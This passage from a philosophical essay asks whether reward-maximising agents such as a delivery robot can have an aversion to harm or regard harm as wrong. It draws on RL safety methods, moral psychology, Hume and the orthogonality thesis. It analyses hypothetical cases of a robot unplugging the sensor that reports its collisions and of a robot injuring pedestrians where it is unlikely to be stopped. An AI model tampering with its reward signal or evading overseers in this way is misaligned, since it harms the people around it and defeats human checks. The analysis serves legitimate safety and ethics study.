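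$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2$$

If the chance of an accident on each trip, p, is one in a billion and the penalty, r, is ten billion, the variance of a trip's score is about 100 billion, although the scores of any two accident-free trips differ by at most 2. The agent would also need a billion trips, on average, to have one accident.

A common way to reduce high variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline is just as hard to estimate, because it has to come from the same erratic data. They conclude that safety should come from constraints outside the learning process.

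The argument assumes that the agent learns about accidents only by having them at their natural rate. Designers can use a simulator to stage dangerous situations much more often than they occur on real roads, and they can penalise near misses, which are far more common than collisions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several rewards of this kind, including penalties for being on course to hit something soon and bonuses for keeping a safe gap.

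*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) tests such terms in simulated traffic. At the higher of two traffic densities, the cars crashed on about 62% of drives under two partial versions of the reward and on 38.8% under the complete one. The extra terms made crashes much less common but did not eliminate them.

Near misses are also only a stand-in for injuries, and an agent can avoid near misses and still injure people. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used similar stand-ins, rewarding or penalising driving habits as well as outcomes. One of them penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

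Another drawback of a penalty for injury is that the agent receives it only after someone has been hurt. This harms nobody in a simulator, but a robot that learns on real pavements needs some other source of warning. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent as it learned to play Atari games and block any move that would cause a catastrophe, such as losing a life. After four hours, a second program that had learned to imitate the person's decisions took over. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without slowing the learning. Saunders and colleagues estimated that in more complicated settings it would need an infeasible amount of human labour.

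In the same experiments, an ordinary agent with no overseer kept having catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned about them. A neural network can lose old lessons as it learns new ones, and an agent that has learned to avoid accidents stops having the experiences that taught it to. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that agents periodically return to disasters for this reason. They added a separate model that predicts how likely a catastrophe is in the near future and lowers the agent's score as that likelihood rises. The agent therefore loses points as it approaches danger, before a catastrophe happens. But somebody has to provide examples of catastrophes for the "fear" model to learn from, and a large enough gain elsewhere in the score can outweigh the penalty.

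Later methods make more use of the moment when a person steps in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier technique, RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when a human starts to take over, so the robot can learn from a collision that a supervisor prevented. *UniIntervene++*'s own method trains a second agent to decide when to take over and what to do, and lets a human override both. These methods can spare people many injuries during training. But a robot penalised for takeovers, rather than for harm itself, learns to avoid whatever makes its supervisor nervous, and it learns nothing about dangers the supervisor doesn't notice.

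### A price and a prohibition

If an action brings in more than a penalty of L takes away, the robot does best to take the action and accept the penalty, whereas a prohibition would rule the action out however much it brought in. A designer can tell which one an agent is following by increasing the reward for the forbidden action. If the robot loses one point per second and L is 1,000 points, it will not drive into a pedestrian to save eight seconds, but it will if the way round is more than 1,000 seconds longer.

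If the possible gains are limited, a high enough penalty can stop a robot from choosing an action that is certain to cause harm. A delivery is worth at most 100 points, so a robot that may decline jobs will never accept certain injury at L = 1,000. It will still accept a small enough chance of injury. Making L infinite does not help, because an infinite penalty multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite. The robot would score a one-in-a-billion risk the same as a certain collision, and on a real pavement it would have no basis for choosing between them. A constraint can avoid this problem because it is separate from the score.

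The best-known study of the difference in people is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

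That part of the story does not apply to the robot, which had no sense of obligation for a fine to displace. A higher L can therefore only make a reward maximiser more careful. Like the parents, though, the robot can still choose to incur a small penalty when it gains more by doing so.

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethical rules but wants to avoid paying money or going to prison. Such a man has "as much reason as a good one" to stay out of trouble. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, applies the idea to robots. He argues that a profit-maximising firm will build machines that minimise its legal liability, whatever moral philosophers recommend.

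Casey's example is a self-driving car with one passenger. Five teenagers run into the road after a ball, and the car can either hit them or swerve and overturn. Under *strict liability*, the firm pays for every injury its car causes. Injuring one passenger costs the firm less than injuring five teenagers, so the car should swerve. Under *contributory negligence*, the firm owes nothing to people whose own carelessness helped to cause the accident. Each choice would cause the same injuries as before, but the firm would now pay only for the passenger's, so the car should drive into the teenagers.

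Judges also use a formula that closely resembles the robot's. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L), or B < PL. For the delivery robot, the burden of going round is 8 points, so it goes round exactly when 8 < pL. Hand's L is the loss to everyone, whereas Casey expects a firm's robot to count only the part that the firm will have to pay.

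Casey does not despair over this, because he thinks an amoral machine will behave as well as a moral one if the law charges firms the right amount for the harm they do. When it doesn't, voters can change the law. Knowing how a car will respond to incentives also makes its behaviour easier to predict. His example is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which keeps close to the posted speed limit. A slightly different speed would change the risk for millions of people, yet hardly anyone thinks Tesla should have consulted a philosopher when choosing it.

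This answers premise 3 well where the law makes firms pay in full for the injuries their robots cause, but often it won't. If a firm pays for only a fraction c of those injuries, perhaps because some victims never sue, the break-even probability rises to 8/(cL). With L at 1,000,000 and c at one quarter, it goes from 1 in 125,000 to about 1 in 31,000. Casey acknowledges that insurance, legal costs and uncertain courts distort the incentives, but he regards these as minor complications. They may matter more for a pavement robot, because its victims' injuries will often be too slight to justify a lawsuit. Even if the firm pays in full, the machine has only a price for injuring people, not a sense that it is wrong. Casey accepts this, since his claim is about how machines behave, not what they care about.

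### People also trade risk for time

A critic may object that this behaviour is not peculiar to machines. People drive when they could walk, and they cross the road away from the lights because it is quicker. Governments make the same trade and publish the rates. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses a *value of a statistical life*, which is the total a group of people would pay for a small reduction in risk that prevents one death among them on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $13.7 million. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million in 2012 prices. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $13.7 million in 2024 prices and $14.2 million in 2025 prices.

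For travel time, USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 per person per hour, in 2024 prices. A table from California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), shows that this is the rate for local personal trips and that journeys between cities count for $28.20. At the local rate, five seconds are worth about three cents. Dividing by $13.7 million gives the risk of death that those five seconds would "buy":

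$$\frac{21.80 \times 5/3600}{13{,}700{,}000} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

That is about 1 in 450 million, or about 1 in 280 million for the robot's eight seconds. One statistical life is worth about 2.3 billion seconds of travel, or about 72 years. If each second is worth one point, a designer who followed the official rates would set the penalty for a death at 2.3 billion points.

USDOT's presentation gives an example that values both time and lives in dollars. A railway crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. Replacing it with a bridge or an underpass would save about $403,000 worth of time and $9.59 million worth of lives each year. That change would save both, but USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel down. Knox and colleagues suggest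 that designers could write a driving reward in money, so that each part has a value somebody has already worked out.

The critic is right that trading some risk for time is not wrong in itself, and that much of what is alarming about the published reward functions is how small their penalties for harm are. But the official figure of $13.7 million comes from small risks, and it doesn't justify causing a certain death for that amount. Someone who would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not usually accept 100,000 times as much in return for being killed. The robot's expected return treats the two cases alike, multiplying L by the probability of death even when that probability is 1. A machine with the official penalty would therefore take an action certain to kill someone if it saved more than 2.3 billion seconds. No parcel robot will ever be able to save that much time,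 but a system that set the traffic signals for a whole country could do so by saving 100 million travellers just over 23 seconds each.

Small risks also add up when one designer writes the policy for many machines. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates this with a rescue service that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. For a single emergency, she thinks it reasonable to choose the certain rescue. Over a hundred separate emergencies, the gamble saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 saved by the cautious policy. So the designer of many machines has a reason to maximise expected value that a rescuer facing one emergency lacks. If each trip carries a 2.2 in a billion risk of death, the designer knows in advance to expect about two deaths in every billion trips. Thoma's example compares lives with lives,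 though, so it doesn't show how to weigh lives against time saved.

If the designer also knows that people will die, the remaining difference from running someone over is how the risk is distributed. Across a billion trips, each person faces a tiny risk and most also benefit from quick deliveries or cheap transport, so they might reasonably agree to the arrangement beforehand. The pedestrian in front of the robot bears all the harm and gains nothing from the eight seconds saved. The robot has also detected this particular person and could avoid hitting them by going round.

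If the penalty is L points per injury, exposing a thousand strangers to a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury has the same expected penalty as driving into one person and certainly injuring them. A designer who thinks the second is worse can't express that judgement by changing L alone, because raising L increases both expected penalties by the same amount.

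## Avoiding harm and regarding it as wrong

With a large enough penalty, the robot goes round the pedestrian, as a careful person would. But according to premise 5, an agent that avoids harm only when harm reduces its reward has no aversion to harm as such, so the robot's detour does not show that it minds hurting people. "Aversion to harm as such" covers several attitudes, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

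### Four attitudes to an injury

An agent has an *instrumental aversion* to harm if it avoids harm because of what harm leads to. The light robot in the earlier collision table went round an adult because the impact would probably have delayed or broken it. If a soft bumper prevented the delay and the damage, the robot would drive into the adult. An agent has a *final aversion* to harm if it avoids harm for its own sake, so it would still avoid harm that didn't set back any of its other goals.

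The judgement that harm is *bad* also covers harm that one's own actions did not cause. If someone slips on an icy pavement and breaks a wrist, that is bad for them even though nobody injured them. Anyone who thinks it is bad has some reason to help them up or to grit the pavement.

To call harm *wrong* is to judge what somebody did. A wrong act is forbidden, so a large enough gain doesn't automatically justify it. The person who did it is to blame unless they have an excuse, such as a brake failure they could not have foreseen. They also had a duty to the victim not to do it, which gives the victim grounds to complain. A stunt performer can waive that duty by agreeing in advance to a fall. An act can be wrong even if nothing bad comes of it, as when a driver speeds past a school while reading a text message and the street happens to be empty.

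Three versions of the delivery robot differ in whether they avoid harm and whether they regard it as wrong. The *unpenalised robot* has no term for injury in its reward. The *penalised robot* loses 1,000 points whenever it injures someone. The *duty robot* has a component that works out what the robot owes people and rejects actions that would breach those duties.

| Attitude | Unpenalised robot | Penalised robot | Duty robot |
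|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental aversion | If a collision costs time or parts | If a collision costs time or parts | If a collision costs time or parts |
| Final aversion | No | Disputed | Possibly |
| Judges injury bad | No | No | Yes |
| Judges injuring someone wrong | No | No | Yes, if it allows for consent and excuses |

In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) outlines a robot similar to the duty robot. Fast rules respond when a situation matches a pattern, and a slower process constructs justifications that the robot can offer to other people. The pattern for harm records a person whose condition changes from happy or satisfied to sad or needy, along with the agent who caused the change. A physiotherapist stretching a stiff shoulder could match this pattern as well as a mugger does, so the robot would also need to represent consent and excuses to judge that someone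 acted wrongly.

Kuipers suggests that the degree of match could serve as a reward signal while the robot is still learning how to respond. A designer who trained a robot this way and then removed the slower process would have a penalised robot.

### Does a penalty create a final aversion?

A critic can object that premise 5 is unfair to the penalised robot. If it avoids injuries only for points, it also delivers parcels only for points. Its willingness to accept some injuries to save time also doesn't show that its aversion to them isn't real, since a parent who takes an icy road to reach a sick child still minds crashing.

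The mathematics supports the critic. The robot would make the same choices if every return were doubled or increased by 100, so the number only records a ranking. The injury term contributes to that ranking in the same way as the delivery term. If a reward maximiser values anything for its own sake, it seems to value whatever the terms of its reward describe.

Someone who defends premise 5 can answer that the robot's real goal is the number it receives as reward. This goal differs from avoiding injury when the robot can injure someone without losing points. Suppose a switch in the bumper reports collisions, and the robot can unplug it in three seconds. Unplugging the switch and driving through takes 55 seconds and earns 45 points, compared with 40 for going round. A robot that maximises the number it receives will unplug the switch. A robot that plans with a model in which the injury itself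 costs 1,000 points will expect −955 points from doing this, so it will go round. The second robot has a final aversion to injuring people, which the first lacks because it is averse only to a signal from its bumper.

Premise 5 is therefore too strong, since some penalised robots do avoid injuring people for its own sake, at least in the sense that they do anything for its own sake. Two weaker claims still hold. First, an agent has no aversion to harm by default, because the weight on injury is zero until somebody sets it or training changes it. Second, a penalty gives the agent a *disvalue*, something that lowers an option's rank, but not the concept of a wrong. The conclusion that designers must supply the protection depends only on the first claim.

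After a collision, the penalised robot has lost the 1,000 points whatever it does next, but the rest of the trip is still worth 50 points. Stopping to call an ambulance would take time and earn nothing, so the robot drives on. It also drives past the person with the broken wrist on the icy pavement, because its penalty covers only injuries it causes.

A designer can add terms for helping, consent and fault. Some philosophers argue that a ranking of outcomes can reproduce the verdicts of almost any theory of duty, provided that the outcomes include who did what to whom. Each new term might make the robot behave more like a decent courier. But injuring someone would still lower its score by the same amount as arriving 1,000 seconds late. A decent courier would think they owed the injured person something quite different from what they owed a customer kept waiting an extra 17 minutes.

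### Reward maximisation as consequentialism

Some consequentialists would deny that the robot lacks anything important. Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that reinforcement learning builds in "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism", the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, measured by pleasure and pain. Roff compares reward to pleasure. Reward has no moral content of its own, and the agent uses it as a signal to find the best act.

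The delivery robot is like a utilitarian in that it maximises something, but it maximises something different. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare, so the pedestrian's pain would easily outweigh eight seconds. The unpenalised robot's reward counts only parcels and seconds. Roff accepts that utilitarianism is not egoism, and notes that utilitarians rely on fellow feeling and moral education to make people consider others, whereas the reinforcement learning agent "has no moral sentiments".

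But suppose a designer wrote a reward that gave everyone's welfare its proper weight. An act consequentialist can say that for an act to be wrong is just for some alternative to have better expected consequences. The low score for driving through the pedestrian would then reflect everything that makes the act wrong. Replying that the robot fails to see the injury as a breach of duty would beg the question, because the consequentialist thinks duties are at most useful rules for producing good outcomes.

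Such rules can be useful. Roff gives the example of someone who jumps a queue because they think their time is worth more than other people's. If everyone did this, there would be no queues. *Rule utilitarians* therefore judge an act by whether it follows a rule that would do the most good if people generally observed it. Critics reply that when breaking the rule would clearly do more good, a rule utilitarian must either break it, which makes them an act utilitarian, or follow it for no good reason.

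Other consequentialists still give the idea of a wrong its own role. In a passage that Roff quotes, John Stuart Mill says that a person has a right to something when society ought to defend their possession of it, and the only reason he gives is general utility. Mill also thought that calling an act wrong implies that the person who did it deserves some punishment, if only from their own conscience. On this view, judgements of wrongness help people decide whom to protect and whom to blame, but welfare ultimately justifies those judgements. Roff objects that rights then carry too little weight, because they depend on what most people in a society feel strongly about.

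On either view, the delivery robot lacks a way to tell whether its reward is mistaken. With or without the right penalty, it searches for the highest return, and that search can't reveal an error in the reward itself. A utilitarian who discovered that somebody had left pedestrians out of the sum would put them back in, because utilitarianism includes a view about whose welfare should count. A consequentialist can therefore agree that a robot with a penalty has no concept of wrongness, but add that it may not need one if its designer chose the weights correctly.

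### When an authority permits harm

Young children can tell that some things would be wrong even if the rules allowed them. In the *moral/conventional task*, a researcher describes a misdeed and asks whether it would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013), children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting someone or pulling their hair is not fine even with permission. The psychologist James Blair reports that healthy people across cultures make this distinction from the age of 39 months.

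For the penalised robot, the authority is its designer. If the designer removes the penalty and retrains the robot, it will drive through the pedestrian. This may be too harsh a test, since brain damage could also change what a person is willing to do. A fairer test is how the robot, with its present penalty, ranks a future without that penalty. A planner that scores future injuries at today's 1,000 points will rank that future low, which resembles the children's answer about hitting. But it will also give a low rank to a future in which it dawdles because nobody penalises lateness. The planner treats lateness and injury alike, whereas a three-year-old can distinguish the rule against talking from the rule against hitting.

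Blair expected psychopaths to have trouble with the task as well. Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent submits, and he proposed that humans have a similar *violence inhibition mechanism*, which responds to signs of distress such as crying. On his account, children learn to treat hitting differently from talking in class because hitting distresses its victim. He thought psychopaths might lack this mechanism, in which case they would see all rules as conventions.

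In 1995, Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten non-psychopathic ones. The psychopaths tended to treat the two kinds of misdeed alike, but they said both were unacceptable no matter who allowed them. The theory seemed to predict the opposite. Blair suggested they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy points out that their answers might equally show that psychopaths regard all norms as moral.

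In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to condemn everything by telling 109 offenders that half the misdeeds on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well they sorted the list, although those who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance. Levy replies that the new instructions asked offenders what other people would think, and an anthropologist can predict a society's moral judgements without sharing them.

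Larger reviews have not supported Blair's prediction. Larsen cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies and 4,376 people, which found that any differences in psychopaths' moral judgements "are by no means robust". Some of the disagreement may come from confusing people's own standards with their knowledge of society's. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy was related to both kinds of judgement.

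The violence inhibition mechanism could still exist, because a victim's distress might stop people from hitting even if it has little effect on how they classify misdeeds. The task is also an imperfect test of moral understanding. Levy notes that pinching someone is probably less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour, although pinching harms its victim more directly. Boxers can also agree to be punched, so even a rule against hurting people can depend on somebody's permission.

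### Bodily reactions to pretend harm

If people have a built-in resistance to violence, it should show in their physical reactions as well as in what they say. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) asked people to carry out five pretend attacks. They hit a man's shin with a hammer, though a pipe protected his leg, and smashed a rubber hand with a rock. They also fired a replica handgun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The experimenter stressed each time that no harm would occur.

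A separate group watched someone else perform the same attacks, and another performed harmless actions that needed similar effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The researchers estimated each person's resistance to blood flow, which rises when blood vessels narrow and is associated with stress. The table gives the average change from rest, in the study's units.

| Group | While waiting to act or watch | Afterwards |
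|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

The people who performed the attacks and the people who watched them reported similar levels of negative feeling, but the performers had a stronger bodily reaction, even while waiting for the first attack. If the reaction came only from imagining the victim's pain, watching should have had the same effect. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the act of harming as well as to its outcome.

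Of the 108 people recruited, one refused to perform any of the actions, and 33 others had no usable readings because of equipment faults and other problems. The readings also varied widely within each group. Another possible explanation is that people find it awkward to threaten a stranger in a laboratory. Neither the watchers nor the people cutting cardboard had to do this.

Later surveys support the distinction between acts and outcomes without relying on a laboratory attack. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) describes studies in which people rated how upset they would be by events such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife or seeing a football player break his leg. People who disliked the idea of performing harmful-looking acts were much less willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart.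 Distress at harmful outcomes predicted their approval weakly at best.

### Aversions learned from reward

The reaction to a rubber knife looks like an aversion to harming for its own sake, but people may learn it through reinforcement. Cushman explains this using two kinds of learning. A *model-based* learner predicts where each action will lead and chooses the one with the best result. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the method described earlier for the delivery robot, is model-free. A model-free learner acts on what Cushman calls "intrinsic value representations (established by a history of reward)" and keeps no record of the results that produced them.

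Experiments with rats show the difference. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it loses interest in eating. Under some conditions, the rat still presses the lever. If it pressed only because it expected food it wanted, it would stop.

The penalised robot can acquire a similar habit. Suppose that training in a simulator has brought its guess for driving through the pedestrian down to −952, and the designer then removes the penalty. A planner that has the new reward function will drive through at the next opportunity. The Q-learning robot still compares −952 with 40, so it goes round. Its guess changes only when an occasional random action takes it through a pedestrian. With a learning rate of 0.1, the guess after n such collisions is

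$$Q_n = 48 - 1000 \times 0.9^n$$

This rises above 40 at the 46th collision. Until then, the robot mostly avoids hitting people even though it is no longer penalised for hitting them.

The robot's habit of avoiding harm is left over from an earlier cost and wears off with experience. It looks like a final aversion by the earlier test, because it continues when harm has no further cost. It is also intrinsic in Cushman's sense, meaning that the value belongs to the action itself and the agent doesn't forecast what will follow. But philosophers who call an aversion intrinsic usually mean that the agent cares about the thing for its own sake.

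An aversion can be final even if it was first learned through punishment. Someone who took up the piano to please their parents may now love playing it, and would carry on if nobody praised them. Similarly, a person may have learned not to hit because adults punished them, yet now refuse to hit because it hurts people. The learning theory explains how such an aversion might begin, but doesn't show that avoiding punishment is still the reason for it.

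Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, describes how children might acquire the habit of avoiding harm. When they hit someone, they see the victim's distress, and adults may punish them. Adults also warn them against hitting, and imagining the consequences can train a child's model-free system without the child hitting anyone again. Crockett adds a third, reflexive system, which holds people back from acting when they expect something unpleasant. On this theory, a person's choice depends on the combined values from all three systems.

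The theory still doesn't explain why another child's tears are unpleasant. On Blair's account, people find others' distress unpleasant from the start, and then learn to dislike the actions that cause it, such as hitting. A robot could learn to avoid those actions in much the same way, but only if its designer gave it a negative reward for other people's distress.

Experiments give this theory some indirect support. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) analysed the choices of 36 people who were trying to avoid electric shocks for themselves or for a stranger. Each person chose between two pictures, which led to a second pair of pictures and then to a shock or no shock. A first choice led to its usual second pair about 70% of the time and to the other pair otherwise. If a shock followed the other pair,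 a model-based learner would repeat the first choice, because it normally led elsewhere, while a model-free learner would switch.

People used both model-free and model-based learning, but they relied more on model-free learning when the shocks were for the stranger than when they were for themselves. On a scale from 0 for purely model-free to 1 for purely model-based, they averaged 0.45 for the stranger and 0.55 for themselves. This modest difference concerns how adults learn which actions cause harm. The participants already wanted to avoid hurting the stranger, so the experiment can't show where that aversion came from.

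*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) tested whether experience can change moral choices. In four experiments, 2,328 participants faced 13 dilemmas between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. After each decision, they learned the outcome. In the first experiment, the share of people who chose to break the rule rose from 51.8% to 68.2% when breaking it always turned out well, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% when breaking it always turned out badly.

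The second experiment also measured how people felt about imaginary acts that looked harmful but hurt nobody, such as firing a prop gun. Their experience with the dilemmas had no detectable effect on these feelings. Thirteen stories may be too few to change a habit that began in early childhood. Even so, Maier and colleagues' results suggest that people can revise their judgements about when harm is justified without losing their emotional aversion to it.

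### Couriers under time pressure

Most human couriers are averse to hurting people and believe it is wrong, yet time pressure can still lead them to endanger others. Domino's Pizza used to promise delivery within 30 minutes, at first giving late pizzas away free and later taking $3 off the price. In 1993, an American jury awarded nearly $80 million to a woman injured when a Domino's driver ran a red light and hit her car. The company dropped the guarantee that year because the public associated it with reckless driving. The guarantee clearly gave drivers an incentive to hurry, though a single crash isn't enough to establish how much it changed the way they drove.

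Couriers who work through apps have a similar incentive, because they often earn more if they complete more deliveries. Yet hardly any would drive into a pedestrian they could see just to save eight seconds, even if they would never be punished. They may still speed, partly because any one fast trip will probably hurt nobody, and partly because pressing an accelerator doesn't look or feel like hitting someone. Cushman and colleagues likewise say that signing an order for torture or pressing a button that releases a bomb may not trigger the aversion people feel towards direct violence. A courier's moral sense therefore protects a pedestrian who is certain to be hit much better than one the courier squeezes past at full speed.

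The way a company penalises delay also affects how much risk the robot takes. Suppose the delivery robot loses 20 points for missing a deadline instead of one point per second. If it has ten minutes to spare, saving eight seconds gains it nothing, so it goes round if squeezing past adds any risk of injury. Going round takes 60 seconds and squeezing past takes 52, so if it has 55 seconds left, it can meet the deadline only by squeezing past. The break-even probability is then 20/L. With L at 1,000, the robot accepts up to a 2% chance of injury, compared with 0.8% when it lost a point per second. A deadline can therefore make most trips safer but the tightest ones more dangerous. Domino's removed a reason to rush those trips when it dropped its guarantee, without having to make its drivers more conscientious.

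## Whether knowing that harm is wrong changes what an agent does

One reply to the argument is that the delivery robot isn't intelligent enough. On this view, a more intelligent agent would learn from books or from watching people that running over pedestrians is wrong, and would then stop doing it. If so, premise 6 fails for capable agents, because designers could leave them to work out the protection for themselves.

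The reply assumes that the agent would learn that the act is wrong and that learning this would change what it does. The first assumption is easy to grant for practical purposes, since language models can already explain why nobody should drive into a pedestrian to save eight seconds. The second is much more doubtful. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether moral knowledge moves people to act, and researchers have recently begun running experiments on language models that bear on the same question.

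### A moral prediction with no weight

Suppose the delivery robot has an extra component that predicts whether people would call an action wrong. It gives 0.99 for driving through the pedestrian and 0.01 for going round. The returns are still 48 and 40, and the robot ranks its options by return, so it drives through. The prediction makes a difference only if somebody subtracts it from the score with some weight k. The robot then goes round if

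$$48 - 0.99k < 40 - 0.01k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k > \frac{8}{0.98} \approx 8.2$$

A perfectly accurate component would lower that threshold to 8. But improving accuracy does not raise k, which starts at zero, like the weight on injury.

The prediction might still affect what the robot does, because people tend to interfere with acts they think are wrong. Suppose a bystander has a chance b of stopping the robot after the collision, so that it earns nothing more. Driving through then earns 48 − 50b on average, and the robot goes round if b is above 16%. It would therefore go round pedestrians on busy streets but drive through them where there are few bystanders. Better moral knowledge would help it predict when it could injure someone without being stopped.

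### Hume on reason and passion

The robot with k at zero fits David Hume's account of motivation. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act without a passion, a term he used for desires and aversions as well as strong emotions. He thought we reason either to compare ideas, as in mathematics, or to discover what causes what. A merchant adds up an account to find out how much will pay his debt, but the total would not move him to act if he didn't want to pay. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another gives us no motive if we are indifferent to both.

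Hume inferred that reason can't hold a passion back either, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and reason produces none. He thought a passion was unreasonable only when it rested on a false belief about what exists or led someone to choose means that wouldn't achieve their end. The delivery robot makes neither mistake, since the pedestrian is in the way and driving through does save eight seconds. Hume concluded that even a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no error of reason.

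Hume was not recommending that preference. He counted benevolence and kindness to children among people's natural instincts, and he thought people mistake these calm desires for reason because they disturb the mind so little. A courier who steers round a pedestrian without any strong feeling may put the choice down to reason, but on Hume's account it came from a calm desire. A robot, however clever, would need to get that desire from somewhere before it would steer round the pedestrian for the same reason.

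The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) suggests that the Humean theory that belief never motivates without a desire is probably still the dominant view. Its opponents include Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon. Some anti-Humeans hold that believing you ought to keep a promise moves you directly, while others hold that the belief creates a desire to keep it. Some virtue theorists make the narrower claim that moral belief reliably motivates only when it is part of a full understanding of the situation and of how to live. All of them hold that someone who isn't motivated has failed to understand something.

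The reply depends on an anti-Humean view, since the robot starts with no desire to protect anyone. It also requires that any motive the robot gains from knowing that harm is wrong be stronger than its motive to save time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motivation is not ordinarily overriding. People who sincerely judge that they ought to do something often do something else. So even if the anti-Humean is right and the robot acquires some motive to go round, its motive to save eight seconds might still be stronger.

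### The amoralist

Philosophers also disagree about how closely moral judgement and motivation are connected. *Motivational internalists* think the connection is necessary. In the version that Bromwich (2013) discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something will be motivated to do it. *Motivational externalists* think the connection depends on something else, such as a wish to do right or to keep the neighbours' good opinion. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* distinguishes internalism from several theses with similar names, including the claim that a moral obligation always gives a person a reason to act. An argument for that claim might show that the robot has a reason to go round, but not that this reason will motivate the robot.

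Internalism seems to support the reply, because if judging an act wrong always motivates, a robot that worked out that running people over is wrong would have some motive not to do it. But internalism also implies that a robot with no motive to avoid running people over has not judged it wrong, whatever sentences it prints. Some internalists are also *noncognitivists*, who think that moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes rather than beliefs. On their view, the robot would need such an attitude before it could make the judgement, so intelligence alone wouldn't be enough. Internalism therefore supports the reply only if thinking well enough is sufficient for making the judgement sincerely.

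Externalists often appeal to the *amoralist*, an apparently rational and strong-willed person who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. If such a person is possible, the simple form of internalism is false. Bromwich mentions psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples. A depressed man may sincerely think he ought to ring his sister on her birthday but feel no inclination to do it.

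Internalists commonly give two answers. The first is that the amoralist uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong". The second limits the thesis to people who are rational or psychologically healthy, so that depression is no longer a counterexample. Either answer may save internalism, but the robot could still injure the pedestrian. Under the first, the output of the robot's moral component only describes what people call wrong. Under the second, a robot with no motive to avoid harm is another exception to the thesis.

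Externalists must also explain why people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do. Someone who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise will ordinarily stop wanting to keep the promise and want to help instead. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that externalists can explain this only by saying that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right. He finds this odd, because a good person would normally care about the stranger directly.

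A robot with a general desire to do whatever is right would behave better as its moral beliefs improved. But its behaviour would also depend entirely on those beliefs, so anyone who persuaded it that the person in front of it didn't matter morally would remove its only reason to brake.

### Orthogonality and its critics

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of thinking to machines. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore be far better than people at all three and have no final goal except delivering parcels.

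The thesis fits Hume's theory well, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't depend on that theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate without desire, a very intelligent agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh them. It might never acquire those beliefs, or its makers might have built it so differently from a person that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. The thesis holds if any one of these is possible, so a critic who claims that intelligence guarantees good behaviour has to rule out all three.

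Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival relies on two different notions of intelligence. A machine would need general intelligence to take control from people, and on their view that includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. If that is right, the thesis can't show that a generally intelligent machine might pursue a foolish goal with disastrous results for everyone.

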